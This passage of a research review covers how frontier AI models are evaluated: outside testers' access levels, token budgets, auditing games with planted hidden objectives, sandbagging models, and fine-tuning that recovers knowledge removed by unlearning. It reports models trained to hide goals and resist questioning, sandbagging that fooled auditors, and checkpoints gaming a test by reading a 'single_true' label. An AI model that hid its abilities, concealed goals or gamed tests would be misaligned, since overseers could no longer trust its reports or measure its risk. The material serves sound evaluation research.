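Outside testers have had short testing windows, but some have had access to several versions of a model. OpenAI gave SecureBio two kinds of Astra checkpoint, including a helpful-only variant for biology. While SecureBio measured capabilities, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. SecureBio also received two configurations with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar practice, in which outside evaluators may test the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both.

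The four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had grey-box access. A special interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could aim later attempts at the weakest stage. An ordinary user would see only that the request had failed.

Access to the chain of thought has been patchier. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days with the model. It could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI had some of Astra's raw reasoning, but it found that the user interface often omitted the reasoning summaries that customers are meant to see, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. The institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor the model during cyber evaluations.

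When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI gave it sensitive information as well as access to the model. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website.

Fine-tuning access is rarer. OpenAI does not mention it in its account of outside access to Astra. Charnock and colleagues found earlier examples, including a 2023 arrangement that let outsiders train an OpenAI model on their own data. They also report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

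The amount of compute outside testers used is the least documented. OpenAI describes Apollo's access as "high-throughput", which indicates that Apollo could send many requests quickly, but OpenAI does not say how many.

### Three levels of access

The EU Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. It describes three standards a developer might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each standard, covering what testers can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have. Each level includes everything in the one before.

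| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box use of the model, with checkpoints, helpful-only variants, raw chain of thought and the ability to switch filters off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the developer's assertions about its internal tests, and the design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
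| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, and the probabilities it assigns to them | A detailed description of internal test methods, and settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | A large rise in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Full use of activations and gradients, and training towards any goal the tester defines | Full internal reports and transcripts, the contents of datasets and the design of the harness | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

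The additional access at the second level helps testers make better use of limited time. If a model has a 1% chance of starting a dangerous answer with a particular word, a tester who sees only the output may need hundreds of attempts to notice, while one who can see the model's word probabilities can read the 1% directly. Fine-tuning on custom data gives testers a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do.

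Charnock and colleagues argue that the parts of an access arrangement depend on one another but are poor substitutes for each other. Detailed documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period because testers then need fewer attempts. But testers who know everything about a model's training data will still miss a backdoor that only white-box methods can find.

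Developers' main objection is security. Someone with access to word probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and the data used to remove its safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks as other industries do, by using controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, or by having testers work on site. They therefore consider AL2 feasible today.

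The scheme gives a mixed result for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's checkpoints and helpful-only variant belong to AL1, and the filter responses that the four firms saw belong to AL2, but Apollo's three days fall far short of even AL1. The name "best practice" fits the time requirement badly, since Charnock and colleagues observe that windows are often much shorter than 20 days. They based the levels partly on what developers have done and partly on their reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

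### What internal teams do

Internal teams clearly have more compute and information than outside testers, but it is harder to show from published documents that they have much more time.

OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated attacks on Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. A tester would need about 2,800 A100s running nonstop to use that much compute in the three days Apollo had. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models that generated the attacks. The internal attackers could also read Astra's chain of thought and the rules its safeguards followed, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to find.

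The internal team can also let a single attempt run for a long time. In one test, Astra worked on a widely used web browser with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model to which it can hand parts of a task). After 29 hours, it found a way to run its own code outside the browser's protections. Experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's security features, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. An outside team with three days could have completed one such attempt and its follow-up, but would have had little time left to analyse the result.

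Some internal tests rely on material that outsiders seldom have. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of coding agents to see how Astra would have behaved. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its assessment also drew on a review of training data, analysis of the model's internal signals and monitoring of the model during internal use.

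OpenAI's figures for Astra are in GPU-hours, hours and numbers of tasks, not in weeks or staff, so they do not show how long its internal evaluation lasted. At least two of its alignment tests were written after Astra had finished training. For those tests, the internal team also had only the time between the end of training and the release, although it had worked with earlier checkpoints throughout.

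Internal teams also do not always use everything available to them. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler (2025) examined developers' public reports for evidence of task-specific fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a version of the model to be as good as possible at one dangerous task and then tests that version. He reported that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had followed through. He also reported that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and do not appear to test those either. A commenter named Daniel, whose team had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled that everyone had agreed then that fine-tuning would come later, but almost three years on it was still not normal practice.

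Adler's review predates the 2026 models, but OpenAI's account of Astra leaves the same doubt. The company says it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that fine-tuning might bring out more capability than its tests did. It did use a helpful-only variant for its most advanced biology tests, but removing refusals is different from training a model to be better at biology.

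For its less advanced biology tests, OpenAI used a version of Astra that refused some questions, and corrected the scores afterwards. Astra answered 63% of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the 80% threshold. This method is cautious because it assumes the worst, but the model's real ability could lie anywhere in that 27-point range.

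OpenAI made mistakes in its own testing despite its greater resources. It revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the tests wrongly. In another test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. Some interim checkpoints worked out how many were correct from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts and is retiring the test, partly for that reason.

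An internal score is therefore also a lower bound on *s\**, usually a higher one than an outsider could reach. A small outside team with fine-tuning rights could still learn something new after months of internal work, provided it tried what the internal team had not.

### Who decides who gets access

The developer chooses its outside testers, and a government can influence that choice. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier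 model.

The official's account is hard to reconcile with earlier testing. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had also tested Claude Mythos 5, even though that model was available only to selected American organisations after a government review. Yet Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release, and eWeek found no explanation for the difference. Anthropic had separately paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident that it blamed partly on failures in its security controls.

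If the American agencies' review lasts until the launch, the White House request to let them go first leaves UK AISI no time to test before release, just as a ban would. OpenAI's published alignment results for Astra include a contribution from UK AISI, but those for Sol and Luna do not. The Sol and Luna results include none from Apollo either, so the White House request may not fully explain UK AISI's absence.

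On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published the story the next day, so both the request and its reversal rest on press reports. If the reports are accurate, a publicly funded institute with long experience of these companies' models lost its access at one government's request and regained it within weeks when that government withdrew the request.

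UK AISI could still test the models after release, but under worse conditions. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a commercial version can hide the model's abilities, and that limits on use may keep testers from making enough attempts. Testers would also find any dangerous ability only after the public already had the model.

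## Experiments that vary time, compute and agent software

A tester can measure part of the elicitation gap by testing the same model with different amounts of effort. Researchers have varied the days spent on the agent software, the compute allowed for each attempt and the number of attempts. Their results indicate how much higher a model might have scored if a short outside test had continued.

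### Days of harness work

In September 2024 METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At first, an agent built on it scored below one built on GPT-4o, an older model. After about four days of work on the agent software, it matched the best public model METR had evaluated. METR still said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities, because this short effort had helped so much and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

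A tester who stopped after the first day would have reported that o1-preview was a weaker agent than GPT-4o. METR had the model for only six days, so it could not find out what a second week of tuning would have added. It also gave only a starting and a final score, for one team and one model, which is too little to show whether the gains were slowing. One of METR's researchers later estimated, from experience with earlier models, that a small effort could fix about half of the failures METR classed as spurious. After the release, other people's harnesses, such as AIDE, substantially improved o1-preview's coding.

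METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could complete its elicitation procedure within a month, but METR had access to o1-preview for about a fifth of that time.

An earlier METR experiment, from March 2024, found much smaller gains from improving the harness. METR compared several agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server. The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time in the same simple harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

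If those results are typical, an outsider using a simple harness may miss little when testing a model that the developer has already trained well as an agent, but may miss most of what an early checkpoint will soon be able to do. METR had reason to doubt the exact figures. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training, and it left out many obvious techniques. Its tasks were also not especially dangerous, and developers may have left more room for improvement on the tasks that matter for safety. Two popular public harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a tester can also underestimate a model by choosing the wrong software.

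Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published techniques for improving a finished model. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much without the technique. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times on many benchmarks and required no extra training. Using a trained verifier to choose the best of 100 candidate answers was equivalent to more than 26 times on a mathematics benchmark, but each final answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

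Fine-tuning for these techniques typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues did not count human labour, which short outside tests often lack. They took their figures from other people's papers, mostly the ones that introduced each technique, and inventors tend to test a technique where it works. The gains look larger than METR's partly because the starting points differ. Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so today's testers start with many of these gains. However, Davidson and colleagues noted that techniques often begin to work only when a model is large enough. A method that failed on last year's model may therefore be worth trying again.

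### What happens as the token budget rises

More recent experiments have focused on compute. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so a long task can use millions of tokens even if the final answer is short. Most tests stop the agent at a fixed budget and count an unfinished task as a failure.

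To see the effect of that limit, a tester can allow each attempt a large number of tokens, record how many it had used when it succeeded, and plot the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count. In METR's 2024 experiment, these curves had flattened by 500,000 tokens, so a tester could have stopped there and missed almost no successes.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, reports hacking experiments that the institute ran alongside the firm Irregular. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 kept improving with larger budgets, while earlier models gained less. Models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks.

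UK AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, *B*:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂ *B*

Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same number of percentage points, *b*. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 8 million tokens would see a success rate of about 16%, and nothing in the result would suggest that it was close to a limit. High scores also require large budgets, because each further gain of *b* points takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

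In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple harness and up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models made ten attempts at each task in five public benchmarks. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue.

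| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
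| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains in the table look small for software because they start from the upper end of the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An outside tester with 1 million tokens per attempt would miss much of what these models can do, while one with 10 million would miss little that McFadyen and colleagues' method could find.

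For the last column, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so a nearly flat curve can still count as improving. FrontierMath's larger gain is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed UK AISI's cyber results. All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had stopped improving because it could get no further, and the newest because it already completed most of the steps.

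UK AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. In medicine, the agent often has no such check, so extra tokens help it less. UK AISI also found that, across cyber and software tasks, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model the institute tested with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

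### One model at two budgets

UK AISI expresses some of its cyber results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

Suppose the developer of this model has promised to add safeguards once its models can reliably do two-hour hacking tasks. An outside tester using the small budget would place the model at a third of that threshold, and the developer might release it without the safeguards. With the large budget, the tester would place it at twice the threshold. The small-budget result supports only the claim that the model is reliable on tasks of up to 40 minutes when it has 2.5 million tokens. It does not show that the model cannot do two-hour tasks, and the large-budget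 result shows that it can.

The developer would have needed a sixfold safety margin to use the first result safely. Even that may not be enough for newer models, because at the frontier the same change in budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. However, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in UK AISI's suite takes 12 hours. The smaller example is more reliable because both of its estimates fall within the range the institute tested.

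A twentyfold increase in the token budget raised the horizon six- or sevenfold. The link between task length and token use implies that the horizon would have risen at least twentyfold if tokens had been the only constraint, so the models also failed some tasks because they lacked the ability or because the simple harness limited them.

One task in UK AISI's suite gives an even clearer false negative. The suite has six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. A report based on the limited test would have wrongly described the model as unreliable on that task.

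UK AISI itself chose the small budget for its trend estimates, both to compare models over time and because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Some of the gap between an outside result and a model's best performance therefore comes from the tester's own choices, and a developer could not close that part by granting more access.

Money is a smaller obstacle on these tasks than you might expect from the number of tokens. In the March experiments, each attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost UK AISI about $10 on average, and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Time could be a bigger obstacle because each agent has to take its steps in order, although a tester can run hundreds of attempts in parallel if the developer allows enough simultaneous requests.

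Irregular proposes choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester who wants the most successes for the money could sensibly choose the budget where this cost is lowest. That budget may still be too low for a safety test, since an attacker with a valuable target would pay more than the minimum cost per success.

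### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same token budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task.

At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens among ten shorter runs instead of using one long run raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench, from 66% to 72%, and was less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. At smaller budgets, splitting lowered the success rate. Ten runs did better than one on Humanity's Last Exam once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, but this took 5 to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An outside tester who divides a small budget among many attempts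 to get better statistics may therefore measure precisely how agents perform when they run out of tokens.

On the hardest tasks, a tester needs to make several long attempts. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. If 30% is the true rate, a tester with time for one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing no success, and a tester with time for three would have a 34% chance.

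The rules for submitting answers also affect the score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half of the runs the harness reported whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions produced 90% of the gain, so a tester could get most of the benefit by allowing only three.

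Whether a safety test should include such feedback depends on whether the attacker would have it. A hacker often would, but a novice who asks how to grow a pathogen has no one to tell them which of ten answers is right. Scores with unlimited submissions can therefore overstate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

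### Whether elicitation is getting easier

The o1-preview case is more than two years old, and better models may need less help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this idea with two coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on extensively. It compared results from Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those from METR's own general-purpose harnesses. One of these, ReAct, is little more than the basic loop.

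Neither product did clearly better. When METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in 14.5%. METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR's earlier checks on other models had given similar results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* made a similar point about agent software, noting that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on the software benchmark SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% for a better result.

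These findings are good evidence that an outsider testing ordinary software skills no longer loses much by using a simple harness. They do not rule out a better harness. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in as the agent works, but METR's tasks have no user, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering more help instead. METR also described its versions of both products as rough. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in another METR harness, Triframe, so a tester with time to try only one could still pick the wrong one.

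Agents might also take over the harness work, which would help outside testers with few engineers. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked AI agents to build harnesses for mathematics, science questions and programming. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average score of human-built harnesses, and four of those five used Claude models. None fully surpassed the human-built harnesses on the science benchmark GPQA or SWE-Bench. The study appeared in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

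Automation has made more progress on the code that runs an evaluation. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent with instructions on how to evaluate other agents wrote code that worked the first time in 62.5% to 65% of cases, compared with 30% to 32.5% for a similar agent without those instructions. A small team with such a tool could spend less of its access window on programming, but it would still have to fix the code in more than a third of cases and work out why the model under test had failed.

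The results on compute mostly suggest that elicitation is not getting easier. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the cyber time horizon rose about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. Newer models saved tokens less consistently, using fewer on four of the six benchmarks.

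Better models need less help with a fixed set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from parallel attempts on all five of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues examined, although this is a loose pattern based on only six models. But once a model solves every task in a suite, testers need harder tasks to find the limits of its abilities, and those take more tokens and longer runs. Elicitation has become easier for tasks that models could nearly do already, but it now takes more compute and time for the hardest tasks they can do, which are the ones most likely to determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

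For outside testers, this makes large budgets and long uninterrupted runs more valuable, and engineering days somewhat less so. The main exception is a new kind of model, because testers' existing harness may not suit it, as METR found with o1-preview. UK AISI is trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, which would help when testers have access for only a short time. It is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Until such methods are ready, a tester can repeat part of a test with a much larger budget, as METR did with Opus 4.5, and report whether the score changed.

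## Experiments that vary access to the model itself

A larger token budget helps only if the model does its best. A model that holds back an ability, or misbehaves only in situations the tester never tries, can look the same after 100 million tokens as after one million. Researchers study this problem by planting a secret in a model and asking testers with different kinds of access to find it. Because they know the secret, they can count how often each method succeeds.

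### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give the answers people prefer.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers planted the hidden objective. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 such mistakes, then trained it to act on them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. One supposed mistake was a harsh penalty for admitting that flaws in training might have affected the model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was part of pursuing it.

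*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. The result fits Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that audits that rely on queries alone cannot be rigorous.

This evidence is limited, though, because only one team worked without deeper access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show how much the weights contributed. The training data included documents describing the reward models' mistakes, which a team could in principle have found by searching the text. A flaw that arose by accident would seldom come with a written description.

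Testers could also learn something about the original model from queries if they knew how to ask. When auditors had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward models' mistakes. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. At that rate, a tester who took 20 samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one clue. Both methods require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not provide.

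Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it to resist questioning. Both methods then failed almost completely. An automated questioner got almost no confessions even when it was given the secret. The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal signals into features people can often interpret. One feature activated whenever the model exploited one of the mistakes and when it read the planted documents. The researchers did not repeat the game with human teams, so they could not say whether this clue would have led anyone to the objective.

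### When deeper access does not help

AuditBench compared tools across many more secrets. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs.

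The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models trained harder not to confess. One such tool pushed models towards honesty, and they often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent then followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

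A tester with good prompts can therefore do better than one who can see a model's internals but cannot interpret them. The comparison does not show what skilled people could do, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. Their agent also lacked two of the most useful kinds of access, the training data and permission to fine-tune the model.

Even the best tool would leave considerable doubt about a model in which a tester found nothing. Suppose a tester starts with a 30% probability that a real model has a hidden behaviour, and would detect that behaviour at the success rates reported in AuditBench. Finding nothing would lower the probability to about 22% with ordinary chat and 15% with the best tool, even if the tester never raised a false alarm.

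### How far queries can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured whether more data could make up for a tester's restricted access. In one experiment, they trained probes, which are small neural networks, to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. They varied the number of transcripts, the size of the probe and how much of the model's internals the probe could access. The score was the probability that a probe rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation.

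The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internal signals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and signals from one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Deeper layers and larger probes added almost nothing. A tester who can see even one layer could use about a thirtieth of the data and do as well, which would matter a great deal if access lasted only three days. The amount of data that access could replace differed between models, and for Mistral, enough data made up for the missing access.

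The value of access also depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers treated two groups differently. Such differences show up in the classifiers' outputs, so more queries helped and internal access added little.

They then simulated a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A tester who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. These classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, but in principle outside testers who use a developer's interface face the same difficulty, because they have to trust that each reply comes from the model they queried and the input they sent.

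### Models trained to hide abilities

A hidden ability affects the elicitation gap more directly than a hidden objective, because it lowers the test score itself. An early study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

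On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

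The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations were often wrong, the models stayed below their full ability no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good attempts instead of showing it correct ones, often worked too, but only if the model's initial attempts were good enough to build on.

Later studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), used the same design. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added an opponent and a time limit. At UK AISI, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, and some of the others had odd but harmless habits meant to mislead. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

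The blue team first had 160 person-hours, or one working week for four people. It had the models' weights and could read their internal signals, but could not train the models. It then had 80 more person-hours in which it could train them. The last two columns of the table give the probability it assigned to sandbagging after each phase.

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
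|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | An honest weak model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two by the end. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. But Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model so closely that neither its transcripts nor its response to new prompts revealed the imitation.

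Probes showed stronger signs of deception in Cedar than in any other model. The blue team gave this result little weight, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The team had the access it needed to catch Cedar, but no good way to tell which of its tools were reliable.

Training gave a much clearer result and worked on both sandbaggers. After fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question, Cedar performed at least as well as it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points.

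It was less reliable for telling sandbaggers from honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. This confusion matters less in a capability test, because the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do, not why it failed earlier.

Fine-tuning can, however, overstate a model's hidden capability. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, which was an overestimate because the password raised it by only 13. The blue team also kept the stage of training with the highest test score, which can inflate a result.

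To remove sandbagging reliably, evaluators have to train the model on the task they are testing. The AI Security Institute reports in its summary that training on one task often removed sandbagging on related tasks, but failed with models that sandbagged selectively. Training the sandbagging models not to refuse requests brought no improvement, so a helpful-only variant would not have solved this problem.

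The blue team took its demonstrations from Claude Opus, which was stronger than the models being tested. Testers of a new frontier model may have no stronger model to get demonstrations from. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

### What changing the weights reveals

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, a process called unlearning. If the knowledge is only suppressed, testers who rely on prompts may wrongly conclude that it is gone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared 65 versions of a small Llama model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They attacked each version with five prompting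 methods and six methods that changed its weights or activations.

The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
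| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only prompt the model treated with representation rerouting would have seen it score barely better than guessing. Changing the weights would have raised that score by 38 points, almost to the original model's level. The original model shows no such difference, presumably because there was nothing to recover. TAR looks like the exception, though its training had also badly damaged the model's fluency.

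Recovering the knowledge took at most 16 steps of fine-tuning and 128 examples. With six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. One step seems unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning. Because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, a small part of the gain could still be new learning.

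These results also matter for models whose weights stay private. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. A tester with fine-tuning rights can therefore get a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. The attacks that changed the model also took less computation than the best prompt attacks, which would help a small team.

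All the unlearning experiments used one base model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier models. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning had a similar advantage at overcoming refusals in nine related models, but nine were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack predicted success with the other.

### The developer's own worst case

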